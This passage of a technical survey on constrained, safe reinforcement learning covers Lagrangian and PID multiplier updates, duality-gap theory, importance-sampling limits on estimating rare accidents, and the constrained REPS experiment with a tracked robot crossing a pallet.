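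The researchers tested the rule on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots cross an arena to reach goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. They trained neural networks with PPO. With integral control alone, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. On a task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed the oscillation at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while reward stayed good, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot at a limit of 200.

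A larger K_I also suppressed the oscillations, but only by making the multiplier swing between extremes, which reduced the final reward. For every K_I below 0.1, total violation over training was lower with the proportional term in all four environments examined. Each result was an average of only four runs, but the evidence that PID control reduces violations is still fairly good because it covers robots of different complexity and a wide range of settings. The cost still exceeds the limit at times, and all the trials were simulated.

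The method also adds more settings to choose, as *CSPO* points out. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate again, and too large a derivative gain makes it react to noise. The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues reduced this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, after which learning hardly changed when they multiplied the rewards by 10 or 0.1.

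Another weakness is that the sum I builds up quickly and takes a long time to unwind when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average of recent violations. This prevents the build-up, but the average returns to zero once the violations stop, so it appears that λ can stay positive only if the cost remains somewhat above the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. Its update includes the classic and PID rules as special cases. The paper reports less oscillation, again only in simulation.

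### Zero duality gap

All of these methods rely on the dual's minimum giving the solution to the original problem. The difference between the dual's minimum and the best constrained reward is the duality gap. Constrained REPS is a convex problem, so its gap is zero under Slater's condition. A CMDP over ordinary policies is harder. Changing the action in one state changes which states come later, so the return is not a concave function of the action probabilities.

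Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero anyway, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. A policy's reward and cost are both linear in the share of time it spends on each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. Any blend of two policies' shares can be produced by a single policy. Blending the best policies for two different cost limits equally therefore gives a policy that meets the limit halfway between them and earns the average of their rewards. The best reward under the halfway limit is at least that average, so the curve of best reward against limit is concave, and every point on it is optimal for some weight on the cost.

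The theorem covers all possible random policies. A real policy has a limited number of parameters, and Paternain and colleagues bound the loss that results. If the parametrised policies can imitate any policy to within an error e in their action probabilities, the dual's value falls short by at most

( B₀ + ‖λ‖B ) e/(1 − γ)

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost of a single step, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With B₀ = B = 1, λ = 1.54, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2.54, on a scale where the return can be at most 100. It grows as λ grows, so it is weakest when the limit is barely achievable.

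The assumptions are demanding. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks used in practice output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of the action distribution, so they cannot approximate every policy. Their algorithm must also find a near-optimal policy for every λ, and Ding and colleagues object that it is unclear how to do this when the problem is not convex. The theorem does not formally cover a KL bound on the update, although Paternain and colleagues expect it could be extended.

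They illustrate the result with an agent that must reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When they found the best path exactly for each λ, the gap vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per λ, it shrank more slowly. When they forced the policy to treat large blocks of neighbouring positions alike, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn the task.

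### The last policy and the average policy

A zero duality gap means that the right λ exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training ends with the right policy. Ding and colleagues prove that after T updates, a method with one policy step per multiplier step has an error at most proportional to 1/√T in both reward and constraint violation. This bound applies to the average over all T policies, where safe policies offset unsafe ones. The swinging two-controller learner satisfies such a bound because its unsafe share averages exactly 0.20 over a full cycle, yet it spends half the time above the limit and reaches 0.35.

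An agent could achieve the average over its policies by storing them all and drawing one at random for each trial. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical because of the memory required, and undesirable where safety matters because the policy drawn may far exceed the limit. They instead prove guarantees for the last policy.

The method adds two terms to the Lagrangian. The first rewards randomness in the policy, so that each λ has exactly one best policy. Without this term, every value of p in the two-controller example scores the same at the optimal multiplier, λ = 2, so knowing λ does not identify the policy. The second term pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero. The next table shows how the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as the required error x shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors.

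| Policy updates per multiplier step | Evaluations grow as | If the error must halve |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to solve the policy problem accurately | 1/x² | 4 times as many |
| One, from any starting policy | 1/x⁵ | 32 times as many |
| One, after solving the first policy problem accurately | 1/x^3.5 | about 11 times as many |
| Two, after solving the first policy problem accurately | 1/x^2.75 | about 7 times as many |

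These results assume finitely many states and actions and exact gradients, with an extension to policies built from a fixed set of features. Earlier guarantees for the last policy often also required every state to be a possible starting state, which is false for a robot that always starts in front of a pallet.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) covers a broader class of policies, including neural networks, but the error includes the sixth root of a measure of what the policy class cannot represent. Ignoring constants, that measure would have to be one millionth to keep its contribution to 0.1.

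Some settings also still lack guarantees for the last policy. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) study agents that, like the pallet robot, see only part of the state. Their bounds are again for the average reward shortfall and the average violation.

### Why the intermediate policies can still be unsafe

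Even a guarantee for the last policy does not cover the policies before it. The duality gap compares two optimal values, and it does not limit the harm done during training. The algorithm that Paternain and colleagues analyse starts with λ = 0, so it first trains an agent that ignores the constraint. With the two controllers, the robot would then topple in half of the trials, and that share would not fall until λ reached 2.

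Stooke and colleagues also note that earlier convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. This condition therefore allows many unsafe updates before the penalty takes full effect.

In constrained REPS, the solver searches for η and λ using recorded rollouts, and the robot runs no controller until the search has finished. The solver can therefore try hundreds of bad multipliers without causing harm. Only the final weights affect what the robot does next, and their safety depends on how representative the recorded rollouts are.

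## Importance weighting: estimating safety and fitting the new policy

The recorded rollouts come from the old distribution q, but the safety constraint concerns the new distribution p. Importance sampling deals with this by counting each rollout according to how much more often p would draw its controller than q did. The importance weight of a controller is w(ω) = p(ω)/q(ω). For any quantity f that a rollout measures, such as the reward R or the safety label S,

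Σ p(ω) f(ω) = Σ q(ω) w(ω) f(ω) ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢ fᵢ

where the last sum runs over the N rollouts. A controller that p draws twice as often as q counts double, and one that p has abandoned counts for almost nothing.

Often the learner knows the weights only up to a constant factor. It then divides by their sum instead of by N:

f̂ = Σ wᵢ fᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This is the self-normalised estimate. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that it is biased but can vary much less than the ordinary estimate, and still converges to the right answer as N grows. It also stays within the range of f, so an estimated safe share lies between 0 and 1. When the safety constraint is active, the dual solver adjusts λ until this estimate equals the required safety level.

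Drawing ω once per trial keeps the weights simple. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) point out in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* that the probability of the rollout given ω is the same under both distributions, so it cancels and the weight is a ratio of two known densities. If a policy adds noise to every action, the weight is instead a product of one ratio per time step. If each ratio has a mean square of only 1.01 and the steps are independent, the mean square of the product over 300 steps is about 20.

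That mean square, M = Σ q(ω) w(ω)², determines the effective sample size, N/M, which is roughly the number of rollouts drawn directly from p that would give an equally precise estimate. If the policy is unchanged, M = 1 and the effective sample size is N. The usual estimate of the effective sample size from the data is one divided by the sum of the squared self-normalised weights.

For the constrained update of the four controllers, M is 1.19, so the effective number of rollouts, N/M, is about 126 out of 150. The entropy-based measure used earlier would give 136. N/M never exceeds the entropy-based number because squaring the weights penalises large ones more heavily.

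### How many rollouts a step needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurately estimating an expectation under p from samples of q takes about exp(KL(p‖q)) samples. A typical draw from p is roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) times as probable under p as under q, so it takes about that many draws from q to get one like it. With far fewer samples, the data lack the draws that matter most to the estimate.

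One of their examples uses tosses of a fair coin to estimate averages for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the rule gives about 3,700 samples, whereas a calculation based on the variance gives 2.8 million. The rule is approximate because the required number also depends on how much log w varies between draws from p. In this example, log w has a standard deviation of 3.9, so the required number can be about 50 times larger or smaller than the rule gives.

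The information-loss bound therefore also protects the safety estimate. The rule multiplies the required number of samples by 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and by 2.2 at ε = 0.8. At 5 nats the factor is about 150, and a typical batch on the pallet task would be worth a single rollout. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the relation also limits how far apart the two distributions can be for a fixed sample size, and that a learner can cover a longer distance in several short stages. Constrained REPS does this by collecting new rollouts after every update.

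The rule does not determine how accurate a particular safety estimate is. With 150 rollouts and a relative entropy of 0.1 nats, the theorem's bound on the average error is above 0.29 for a quantity that is always 1, which is too loose to check a safety level of 0.8. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not look for error bounds that practitioners could use.

### When the average hides a disaster

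The rule fails a safety constraint in the earlier example where the probability of a wrecked robot rises from one in a million to 1%. The KL divergence is 0.082 nats, so exp(KL) is 1.09 and the old data look almost as good as new. But a rollout that wrecks the robot has a weight of 10,000, and

M = 0.01²/0.000001 + 0.99²/0.999999 ≈ 101

The effective sample size is therefore about a hundredth of the actual size. The table compares this case with two earlier updates, each with 150 rollouts. Its figures for the large safety step are based on the assumption that the update changes only the balance between safe and unsafe controllers.

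| Update | KL in nats | Rollouts × exp(−KL) | M | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four controllers, safety level 0.9 | 0.100 | 136 | 1.19 | 126 |
| Safe share from 0.2 to 0.8 in one step | 0.832 | 65 | 3.25 | 46 |
| Disaster from one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 138 | 101 | 1.5 |

The learner would probably not detect this, because its batch almost certainly contains no disaster. In that case, all the weights are equal, the estimated effective sample size is the full 150, and the self-normalised estimate of the disaster rate is zero.

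In Chatterjee and Diaconis's separate theorem for rare events, the relevant divergence compares q with p restricted to the event. In the disaster example this is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, so the old policy would need about a million rollouts. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, sharpen this into an exact condition. The number of samples must be large compared with the weight of an event drawn from the new distribution, divided by the event's probability under that distribution. Here that ratio is 10,000/0.01, again a million. The old distribution must therefore produce the event many times.

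Data from a cautious policy are poor evidence about a riskier one. In 10,000 rollouts, the new policy would wreck the robot about 100 times, enough to reveal its risk, while the old policy would wreck it 0.01 times on average. Importance sampling helps with rare events when the sampling distribution produces them more often than the target does, but safe exploration deliberately samples from a policy that produces them less often.

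Checks based on the same data do not reliably catch the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches, and trusting the estimate when this average is small, for instance below 0.01. In the coin example, the check correctly showed that there were too few samples. But they also give a case where it fails. If q is uniform over many points and p puts half of its probability on one of them, the check passes until a sample from q lands on that point. The disaster example has the same structure.

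Self-normalising discards one small clue. In the disaster example, every rollout the learner is likely to see has a weight of 0.99 instead of 1, so the ordinary estimate of the safe share is 0.99, which is correct. The missing 1% belongs to something the learner has never observed. In a real batch, though, the weights vary, and with M = 1.19 their average has a standard error of about 0.035, which would hide a gap of 0.01.

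### A bound that uses the squared weights

Metelli and colleagues build M into the update itself. The logarithm of M is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which resembles KL divergence but gives large probability ratios much more influence. Applied to a safety label, which is always 0 or 1, their bound is

Σ p(ω) S(ω) ≥ (1/N) Σ wᵢ Sᵢ − √( (1 − κ) M / (κN) )

and it holds with probability at least 1 − κ. Their method, policy optimisation via importance sampling (POIS), maximises such a lower bound on reward instead of the estimate. Moving further from the data raises M and so lowers the score, unless the estimated gain is large enough to make up for it.

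Constrained REPS does not have to estimate M from the rollouts, because M has an exact formula when both upper-level policies are Gaussian. M therefore cannot look small just because the data contain no disasters. If the update only shifts the mean, M = exp(2 KL), which is 1.22 at 0.1 nats. Widening the policy is more dangerous, because M becomes infinite once the new variance in any direction reaches twice the old one. (The paper states this condition for standard deviations, but its formula for M gives it for variances.) For example, making the standard deviation one and a half times as large in one direction makes M infinite, even though the KL is only 0.22 nats.

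A limit on M also restricts how fast a rare event can become common. An event with old probability r has a new probability of at most r + √((M − 1) r (1 − r)). With M = 1.2, a one-in-a-million risk can rise to at most about 0.00045. The KL bound of 0.082 nats allowed it to rise to 0.01, so the limit on M is much tighter, but it still permits a 450-fold increase.

The lower bound is a very loose guarantee. With κ = 0.05, M = 1.19 and 150 rollouts, it subtracts 0.39 from the estimated safe share, so an estimate of 0.9 guarantees only 0.51. Reducing the deduction to 0.05 would take about 9,000 rollouts. In the disaster example the bound subtracts 3.6, so it correctly gives no guarantee.

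In practice, Metelli and colleagues tune κ. On a cart-pole balancing task, κ = 0.2 made the learner too cautious to reach the best policy, values near 1 made the penalty too weak, and 0.4 worked best. But at κ = 0.4 the bound holds with a probability of only 60%, which is too low for a guarantee, though the penalty still discourages overconfident steps.

With linear controllers, the version of POIS that samples whole parameter vectors clearly beat TRPO and PPO at balancing the pole. On another pendulum task it did worse than both, because it weights whole rollouts and cannot credit a good action in a bad rollout. These experiments measured reward, so they support using M to control the step size but do not test whether the bound keeps exploration safe.

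### The margin a safety estimate needs

Even without weighting, 150 rollouts give only a rough estimate of safety. If the true safe share is 0.8, the standard error is

√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 150 ) ≈ 0.033

If the learner accepts a policy whose estimated safety is exactly 0.8, the true value is below 0.8 about half of the time. To be 95% confident of reaching the level, it has to aim 1.645 standard errors higher, at an estimate of about 0.85. If weighting halves the effective sample, the target rises to about 0.87. (This uses the common approximation of replacing N by the effective sample size, which ignores any relation between a rollout's weight and its safety.)

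The margin uses part of the information-loss bound. Raising the safe share from 0.75 to 0.80 requires at least 0.007 nats, and raising it to 0.85 requires at least 0.030. With ε = 0.1, this leaves less room to improve the reward, but this drawback is moderate compared with missing the safety level in half of all updates.

Even if none of 150 independent rollouts is unsafe, the policy's true rate of unsafe rollouts could be about 2%, because a policy with that rate has a 5% chance of producing 150 safe rollouts in a row. After N rollouts that are all safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is roughly 3/N. It therefore takes about 3,000 safe rollouts in a row to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

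These margins cover sampling error but not the optimisation bias described earlier, which comes from choosing weights and checking them on the same rollouts. If that bias lowers the estimated unsafe share to 0.10 when the true share is 0.20, an extra margin of 0.05 does not make up the difference. The learner has to measure safety on rollouts that were not used to choose the weights.

### From weighted samples to a policy

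The dual solution gives a weight for each controller already tried, but the robot needs a distribution to draw new controllers from. Pecka and colleagues obtain this distribution in two ways, weighted maximum likelihood and resampling.

Weighted maximum likelihood looks for the Gaussian under which the weighted samples are most probable. If w̃ᵢ is the weight of sample i divided by the sum of all weights, the new mean and covariance are

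m = Σ w̃ᵢ ωᵢ  and  C = Σ w̃ᵢ (ωᵢ − m)(ωᵢ − m)ᵀ

The fit uses only these averages, not the safety labels, so the fitted policy can violate the constraint. Suppose a controller has one parameter, the safe controllers with high weight are at −1 and +1, and everything between −0.5 and 0.5 is unsafe. With half of the weight at each point, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The weighted samples are all safe, but the fitted standard normal distribution draws an unsafe controller about 38% of the time, and its most probable controller, at 0, is in the middle of the unsafe region. More rollouts would not help, because the fit already matches the mean and variance exactly and a single Gaussian has only one peak.

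Fitting only one of the clusters solves this. A Gaussian centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 is unsafe only 2.3% of the time. A mixture with one such Gaussian on each cluster is just as safe and keeps both ways of crossing the pallet, but it requires choosing the number of peaks.

Resampling avoids the Gaussian by drawing each recorded controller with a probability equal to its normalised weight. Used alone, it only repeats controllers that the learner has already tried, so continued exploration requires adding noise to each draw. The noise brings back some of the risk. With a standard deviation of 0.25 around the two safe points, 2.3% of draws fall into the gap, and with 0.5 about 16% do.

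The learner can easily detect a bad Gaussian fit if the old policy also visited the gap. It can estimate the safe share again using new weights g(ω)/q(ω), where g is the fitted Gaussian. The penalty had reduced the weights of the unsafe rollouts in the gap to almost nothing. The new weights restore them, which pushes the estimated unsafe share towards 38%. Since g and q are both Gaussian, the learner can also compute the true information loss exactly. If the fit violates either limit, the learner can take a smaller step towards the new mean and covariance.

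### Fitting noise and the information-loss bound

The fit can violate the KL bound even when a single peak is appropriate. Akrour, Peters and Neumann found in *Constraint-Space Projection Direct Policy Search* that these violations are large and grow as samples become scarce. They compared three methods on 11 smooth random functions of two parameters, with ε = 0.1 and 27, 9, 6 or 3 samples per update. REPS with a weighted fit did well with 27 samples but converged too early with few, because its steps were much larger than the bound allowed.

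Estimation noise alone moves a distribution by about k/(2N) nats on average when k numbers are fitted to N samples, even if all the weights are equal and the reward therefore has no effect. A two-dimensional Gaussian has five numbers to fit, so the noise comes to about 0.28 nats with 9 samples and 0.09 with 27, which is nearly the whole bound of ε = 0.1. The six-parameter pallet controller has 27 numbers to fit, so 150 rollouts also give about 0.09 nats. An update with this bound might therefore move the policy as much through noise as through the reward.

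MORE, a method that Abdolmaleki and colleagues published in 2015, removes the fitting step. It fits a quadratic function R̂(ω) to the observed rewards. A Gaussian multiplied by the exponential of a quadratic is again Gaussian if its covariance remains valid, so the update gives the new policy directly:

p(ω) ∝ q(ω)^(η/(η + h)) exp( R̂(ω)/(η + h) )

Here h is the multiplier of a separate limit on entropy. The new policy satisfies the KL bound exactly no matter how few samples there are, but the quadratic may be inaccurate. In the comparison by Akrour and colleagues, MORE performed poorly with 3 or 6 samples, which is unsurprising because a quadratic in two dimensions has six coefficients. A quadratic in the six pallet parameters has 28 coefficients.

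Akrour and colleagues propose a third approach, which runs gradient ascent on the importance-weighted reward and maps every candidate Gaussian back to one that satisfies the limits. It performed much better than the other two with few samples and about as well with 27. In the runs whose divergence they show, almost every step diverged by exactly the permitted 0.1 nats. The evidence comes from a toy problem, but learners in other settings should also enforce the bound on the policy they will actually run.

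None of these corrections guarantees the safety level. For example, MORE would still produce a single Gaussian in the two-cluster example, and any Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation below about 2 is unsafe more than 20% of the time.

### Keeping enough variation

KL divergence combines shifts in a policy's mean and changes in its spread into one number. For a Gaussian over one parameter, 0.1 nats allows an update to shift the mean by 0.45 standard deviations or shrink the standard deviation by 30%. Ten updates that only shrink the standard deviation would leave less than 3% of its original value, and exploration would practically stop.

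MORE therefore adds a limit on the loss of entropy, H(q) − H(p) ≤ β, where H measures how spread out a distribution is. With β = 0.02, one update can shrink the standard deviation by at most 2%, and ten updates leave at least 82% of it. The mean can move as far as before. Akrour and colleagues explain that separate limits allow larger changes to the mean and to the orientation of the covariance while still limiting the loss of variation. *Model-Free Trajectory-based Policy Optimization with Monotonic Improvement* (2016) uses the same limit for policies that act at every time step. The limit matters even more there, because a change at one step alters which action is best at others, and a policy that has already narrowed cannot adapt.

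A wider policy can be less safe. Suppose a controller is safe when its parameter is above 0.5, and the policy's mean has reached 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% of draws are unsafe, and with 0.25 only 2.3% are. A strict entropy limit keeps the policy wide, so its mean has to move deeper into the safe region to satisfy the safety constraint, and the reward may be lower there. If the safe region is narrow, there may be no Gaussian that meets both limits. An engineer who adds an entropy constraint to constrained REPS has to check that the policy can still reach the required safety level.

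### Reusing rollouts from earlier updates

The same weights let a learner reuse rollouts from before the latest batch, which is useful when each rollout requires a real trial. The denominator must then be the density of the distribution that generated the combined data. If the data consists of equally large batches from several earlier policies, this is the average of their densities.

*Model-Free Trajectory-based Policy Optimization with Monotonic Improvement* reuses data from all time steps and from a limited number of past updates. To estimate which states the robot visits, it uses a simpler rule that gives data less weight as they age, with the weight falling more slowly when the KL bound is small. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) also reuses earlier trajectories, and some of its error bounds are tighter when the old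 policy parameters are close to the current ones.

How quickly old data become less useful depends on whether successive updates move the policy in the same direction. The next table shows this for a Gaussian policy whose mean shifts in one direction by 0.1 nats per update while its covariance stays fixed. Each batch has 150 rollouts.

| Updates since the batch | KL from that batch in nats | Effective sample size for the new policy |
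|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 123 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 67 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Two or three batches are worth keeping here, and a batch from five updates ago is only as informative as a single rollout. Near the end of learning, when the policy hardly changes, the learner could keep many more. Old batches may also contain accidents that the current policy rarely produces, so they can help estimate a risk that later updates might bring back.

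### Testing a policy before running it

The estimates above help choose an update, but deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to run the updated policy is a separate step. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) presents an algorithm for which the user sets a minimum performance and an error probability κ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most κ.

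Methods of this kind use one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's performance. The learner accepts the candidate only if the bound exceeds the minimum, and otherwise keeps the current policy. Because the test data played no part in the choice, luck that favored the candidate during selection does not bias the test. To check a safety level, the learner would bound the safe share instead of performance.

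The strength of the guarantee depends on the bound. Suppose the learner keeps 75 of its 150 rollouts for the test and, for simplicity, these come directly from the candidate policy. With 95% confidence and a required safety level of 0.8, Student's t-test requires an estimate of about 0.87, while Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the values lie between 0 and 1, requires about 0.94.

The t-test is less demanding because it assumes that the average is approximately normal, which large importance weights can make false. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that importance-weighted returns often have heavy upper tails, and that Thomas and colleagues therefore call policies that pass a t-test "semi-safe". Chatterjee and Diaconis show that a small estimated variance can be misleading. A learner that stops once its estimated variance is small enough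 will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on its tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. In the coin example, the estimated error stayed small for up to a million samples while the actual error was much larger.

When importance-weighted values have a heavy upper tail, a sample that misses a few huge values gives an average that is too low. Underestimating a non-negative reward makes the learner reject some good policies. The error is more dangerous for a cost such as the unsafe share, because it makes an unsafe policy look safe. It is therefore better to use ordinary weights to put a lower bound on the safe share than to put an upper bound on the unsafe share.

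The chance of error accumulates over repeated tests. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the probability of at least one mistake over k rounds of improvement is at most 2κ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kκ, up to a maximum of 1. At κ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and is no longer informative. Keeping the total at 5% over the 30 updates of a long pallet run would require κ = 0.0017 per update. With 75 test rollouts, Hoeffding's inequality then subtracts 0.21 from the estimate, so even a perfect record could not certify a level of 0.8. An exact binomial test would easily certify that level from the same record, but it works only for unweighted rollouts.

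Later work keeps the split and looks for tighter or more convenient bounds:

- *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines importance weights with a learned model of the returns, so that the weights only have to correct the model's errors. On the mountain-car task it gained much more than plain importance sampling, which rejected policies that differed much from the old one. Most of the candidates there were good, however, and that favours any test that accepts more.
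- *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses an inequality that takes the observed variance into account. It computes upper and lower bounds for a policy without running it, and deploys new models on that basis.
- *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests the improvement over the current policy instead of the new policy's absolute value. It reports how often the procedure returns a worse policy as well as how much value it gains.
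- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the two stages to language models, with a t-test or Hoeffding's inequality. While choosing a candidate it already predicts whether the model will pass, so that the test data are less often wasted.

Conformal methods instead use held-out data to aim for an average risk on a new case that is below a target, without assuming any particular distribution of outcomes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) collects data with a policy known to be safe, then uses one part of the data to improve the policy and the rest to calibrate the risk. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) weights the calibration samples and includes the weight of the new case in the total. Such methods commonly count the new case as a failure until its outcome is known. In the disaster example,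 a controller with a weight of 10,000 would then outweigh all 150 safe rollouts together and get an estimated risk of 98.5%, compared with a self-normalised estimate of zero.

When constrained REPS trains in a simulator, it can test a newly fitted policy's safety more simply, by running the policy and counting the safe rollouts. The next update needs about 150 rollouts of that policy anyway. If the simulator is fast, the learner can run several thousand and accept the policy only if enough of them are safe. This avoids large importance weights and the bias from choosing and testing a policy on the same data, and it exposes bad Gaussian fits. It can't detect errors in the simulator itself, however many rollouts the learner runs.

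## Checking each trial before it runs: the robot experiment

In the experiment that introduced constrained REPS, Pecka and colleagues used a simulator to label every rollout during learning as safe or unsafe. The update estimated the share of safe rollouts from these labels. They then tested each new controller in the simulator before running it on the real robot. The real robot carried out only 20 learning trials, so almost all the evidence about the method's safety comes from the simulator.

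### The pallet task

In the task from the first section, the robot has 30 seconds to cross a wooden pallet, and the reward is the distance it covers. Six numbers determine how it tilts its flippers. As it drives, it builds a map from laser scans and uses it to find the height of the ground ahead.

The commanded speed never changes, but poor flipper positions strain the motors or make the tracks slip, which slows the robot. With a bad controller, the robot gets stuck in front of the pallet. The researchers chose this task because it clearly separates good from bad controllers and safe from unsafe ones.

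The simulator marks a rollout as unsafe if the robot topples over, decelerates sharply against the ground or an obstacle, or touches something with a delicate part such as a sensor. The paper's conclusion gives a total of about 2,000 simulated rollouts, enough for about 13 updates at about 150 rollouts each. That total is too small for the run that later continued on the real robot, which had 29 updates in simulation and would have needed about 4,350 rollouts.

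### Eight runs in simulation

Pecka and colleagues plotted eight learning runs. Six required a safety level of 0.8. Of these, four fitted a Gaussian after each update and two resampled the recorded controllers. The other two runs had no safety constraint, so they behaved like contextual REPS.

In both unconstrained runs, mean safety quickly fell to almost zero because the robot crossed faster but hit the ground too hard. One of these runs reached a higher reward than any constrained run, which suggests that the fastest crossings are unsafe.

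In the constrained runs, reward rose for about ten updates and then stayed high while the learner adjusted the policy to raise safety. But mean safety was below 0.8 most of the time. The researchers attribute this to the complicated distribution of safe controllers, which was far from Gaussian. The resampled runs tended to be safer.

The initial value of a single parameter also strongly affected safety. One run started near a local maximum of safety, and its reward rose very slowly while its safety was above the required level.

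Both unconstrained runs collapsed, which is good evidence that the constraint had an effect. The advantage of resampling is less certain. Three Gaussian runs and both resampled runs started from the same value of that influential parameter. Even if both resampled runs had been safer than all three Gaussian ones, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

Errors in the safety labels would also not appear in the plots, because the same simulator supplied the labels for learning and measured the results. If it wrongly labels a controller safe, that controller counts as a success in both learning and evaluation. The researchers kept the context at zero throughout, partly to compare the results with earlier work, so the runs provide no evidence about pallets of different heights.

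### Twenty trials on the real robot

One of the best simulated policies then continued learning on the real robot. The researchers drew controllers from the upper-level policy, tested each one in the simulator, and kept drawing until ten had passed. The robot ran these ten, and the update used the distances it covered. The researchers then repeated this with the updated policy. They did not reuse the simulated rollouts for these updates, because errors in the simulator could have biased the rewards.

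| Iteration | Where the rollouts ran | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Simulator | 0.80 ± 0.01 |
| 30 | Real robot | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| 31 | Real robot | 0.85 ± 0.05 |

The reward fell when the policy moved to the real robot, then rose above the simulated value. The paper does not define the ± values. If they are standard deviations over ten trials, the rise from 0.73 to 0.85 is about 3.4 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. If they are standard errors, the rise is only about 1.1 standard errors. The paper reports only one such run.

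Pecka and colleagues consider the policy converged at this point. They also argue that the simulated optimum must have been close to the real one, because constrained REPS does not allow large changes. Ten trials per update are weak support for this. If the researchers fitted a Gaussian, they had to estimate 27 numbers from ten samples. By the rule in the previous section, noise alone would then move the policy by about 1.35 nats. The rule is rough for so few samples, but this is far above the bound of 0.1 in the paper's toy example. (The paper gives no ε for the robot.)

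The researchers say that the learning process itself was safe, but they do not report how many accidents occurred in the real trials. Even if all 20 trials were safe, the true accident rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The researchers also compared the learned policy with Adaptive Traversability, the earlier method that included safety in the reward, using ten rollouts of each. The distribution of the robot's pitch was essentially the same under both, and the researchers conclude from the accelerations that the new policy was no more dangerous. This is a good result for constrained REPS, because Adaptive Traversability had needed a large hand-labelled dataset. However, the comparison pools accelerations from whole rollouts, and a hard impact is so brief that it could hardly show up in the pooled data.

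### The constraint and the veto

The safety constraint changes the upper-level policy, while the simulator check rejects individual controllers drawn from that policy. Since a perfect check keeps every real trial safe whichever controllers are drawn, Pecka and colleagues argue that missing the level of 0.8 did not endanger the robot and only meant drawing more controllers before finding a safe one.

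The constraint is still useful because a simulator that makes mistakes passes more unsafe controllers when the policy proposes more of them. For the last column of the next table, suppose that the simulator passes every safe controller and mistakenly passes one in 20 unsafe controllers.

| Safe share of the policy | Controllers simulated per real trial, perfect veto | Unsafe share of real trials, imperfect veto |
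|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.2% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.20 | 5 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 49% |

The unconstrained runs ended with almost no safe controllers, as in the bottom row. With the same simulator, about half of their real trials would be unsafe, compared with about one in 80 for a policy that meets the 0.8 level.

But the veto also switches off the constraint during real learning. All ten controllers in a real batch have passed the check, so if the simulator supplies their safety labels, the estimated unsafe share is zero. The safety multiplier λ is then also zero, and the update becomes ordinary REPS, which can move the policy back towards fast, unsafe controllers without penalty. The veto should reject these, but the policy's safe share may fall from one real batch to the next, which makes any mistake by the simulator more harmful. Including the rejected controllers in the safety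 estimate would prevent this, and the learner already has their labels.

### The information cost of a veto

A veto changes the distribution of controllers that actually run. If the policy p has a safe share s, the vetoed distribution p′ gives unsafe controllers a probability of zero and divides the probability of every safe one by s. The ratio p′(ω)/p(ω) is then 1/s wherever p′ is positive, so

KL(p′‖p) = log(1/s) = −log(s)

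At s = 0.8 this is 0.22 nats, more than twice a bound of 0.1. At s = 0.5 it is 0.69, and at s = 0.05 it is 3.0.

The information-loss bound concerns the divergence from the old policy q, which is

KL(p′‖q) = −log(s) + Σ p′(ω) log( p(ω)/q(ω) )

The constrained update of the four controllers had a safe share of 0.9 and an information loss of 0.1 nats, equal to the bound. Vetoing the unsafe controller contributes the first term, 0.105 nats. The second term is 0.213 nats, because the update had moved probability towards the remaining controllers. The distribution of controllers that run therefore diverges from the old policy by 0.318 nats, over three times the bound.

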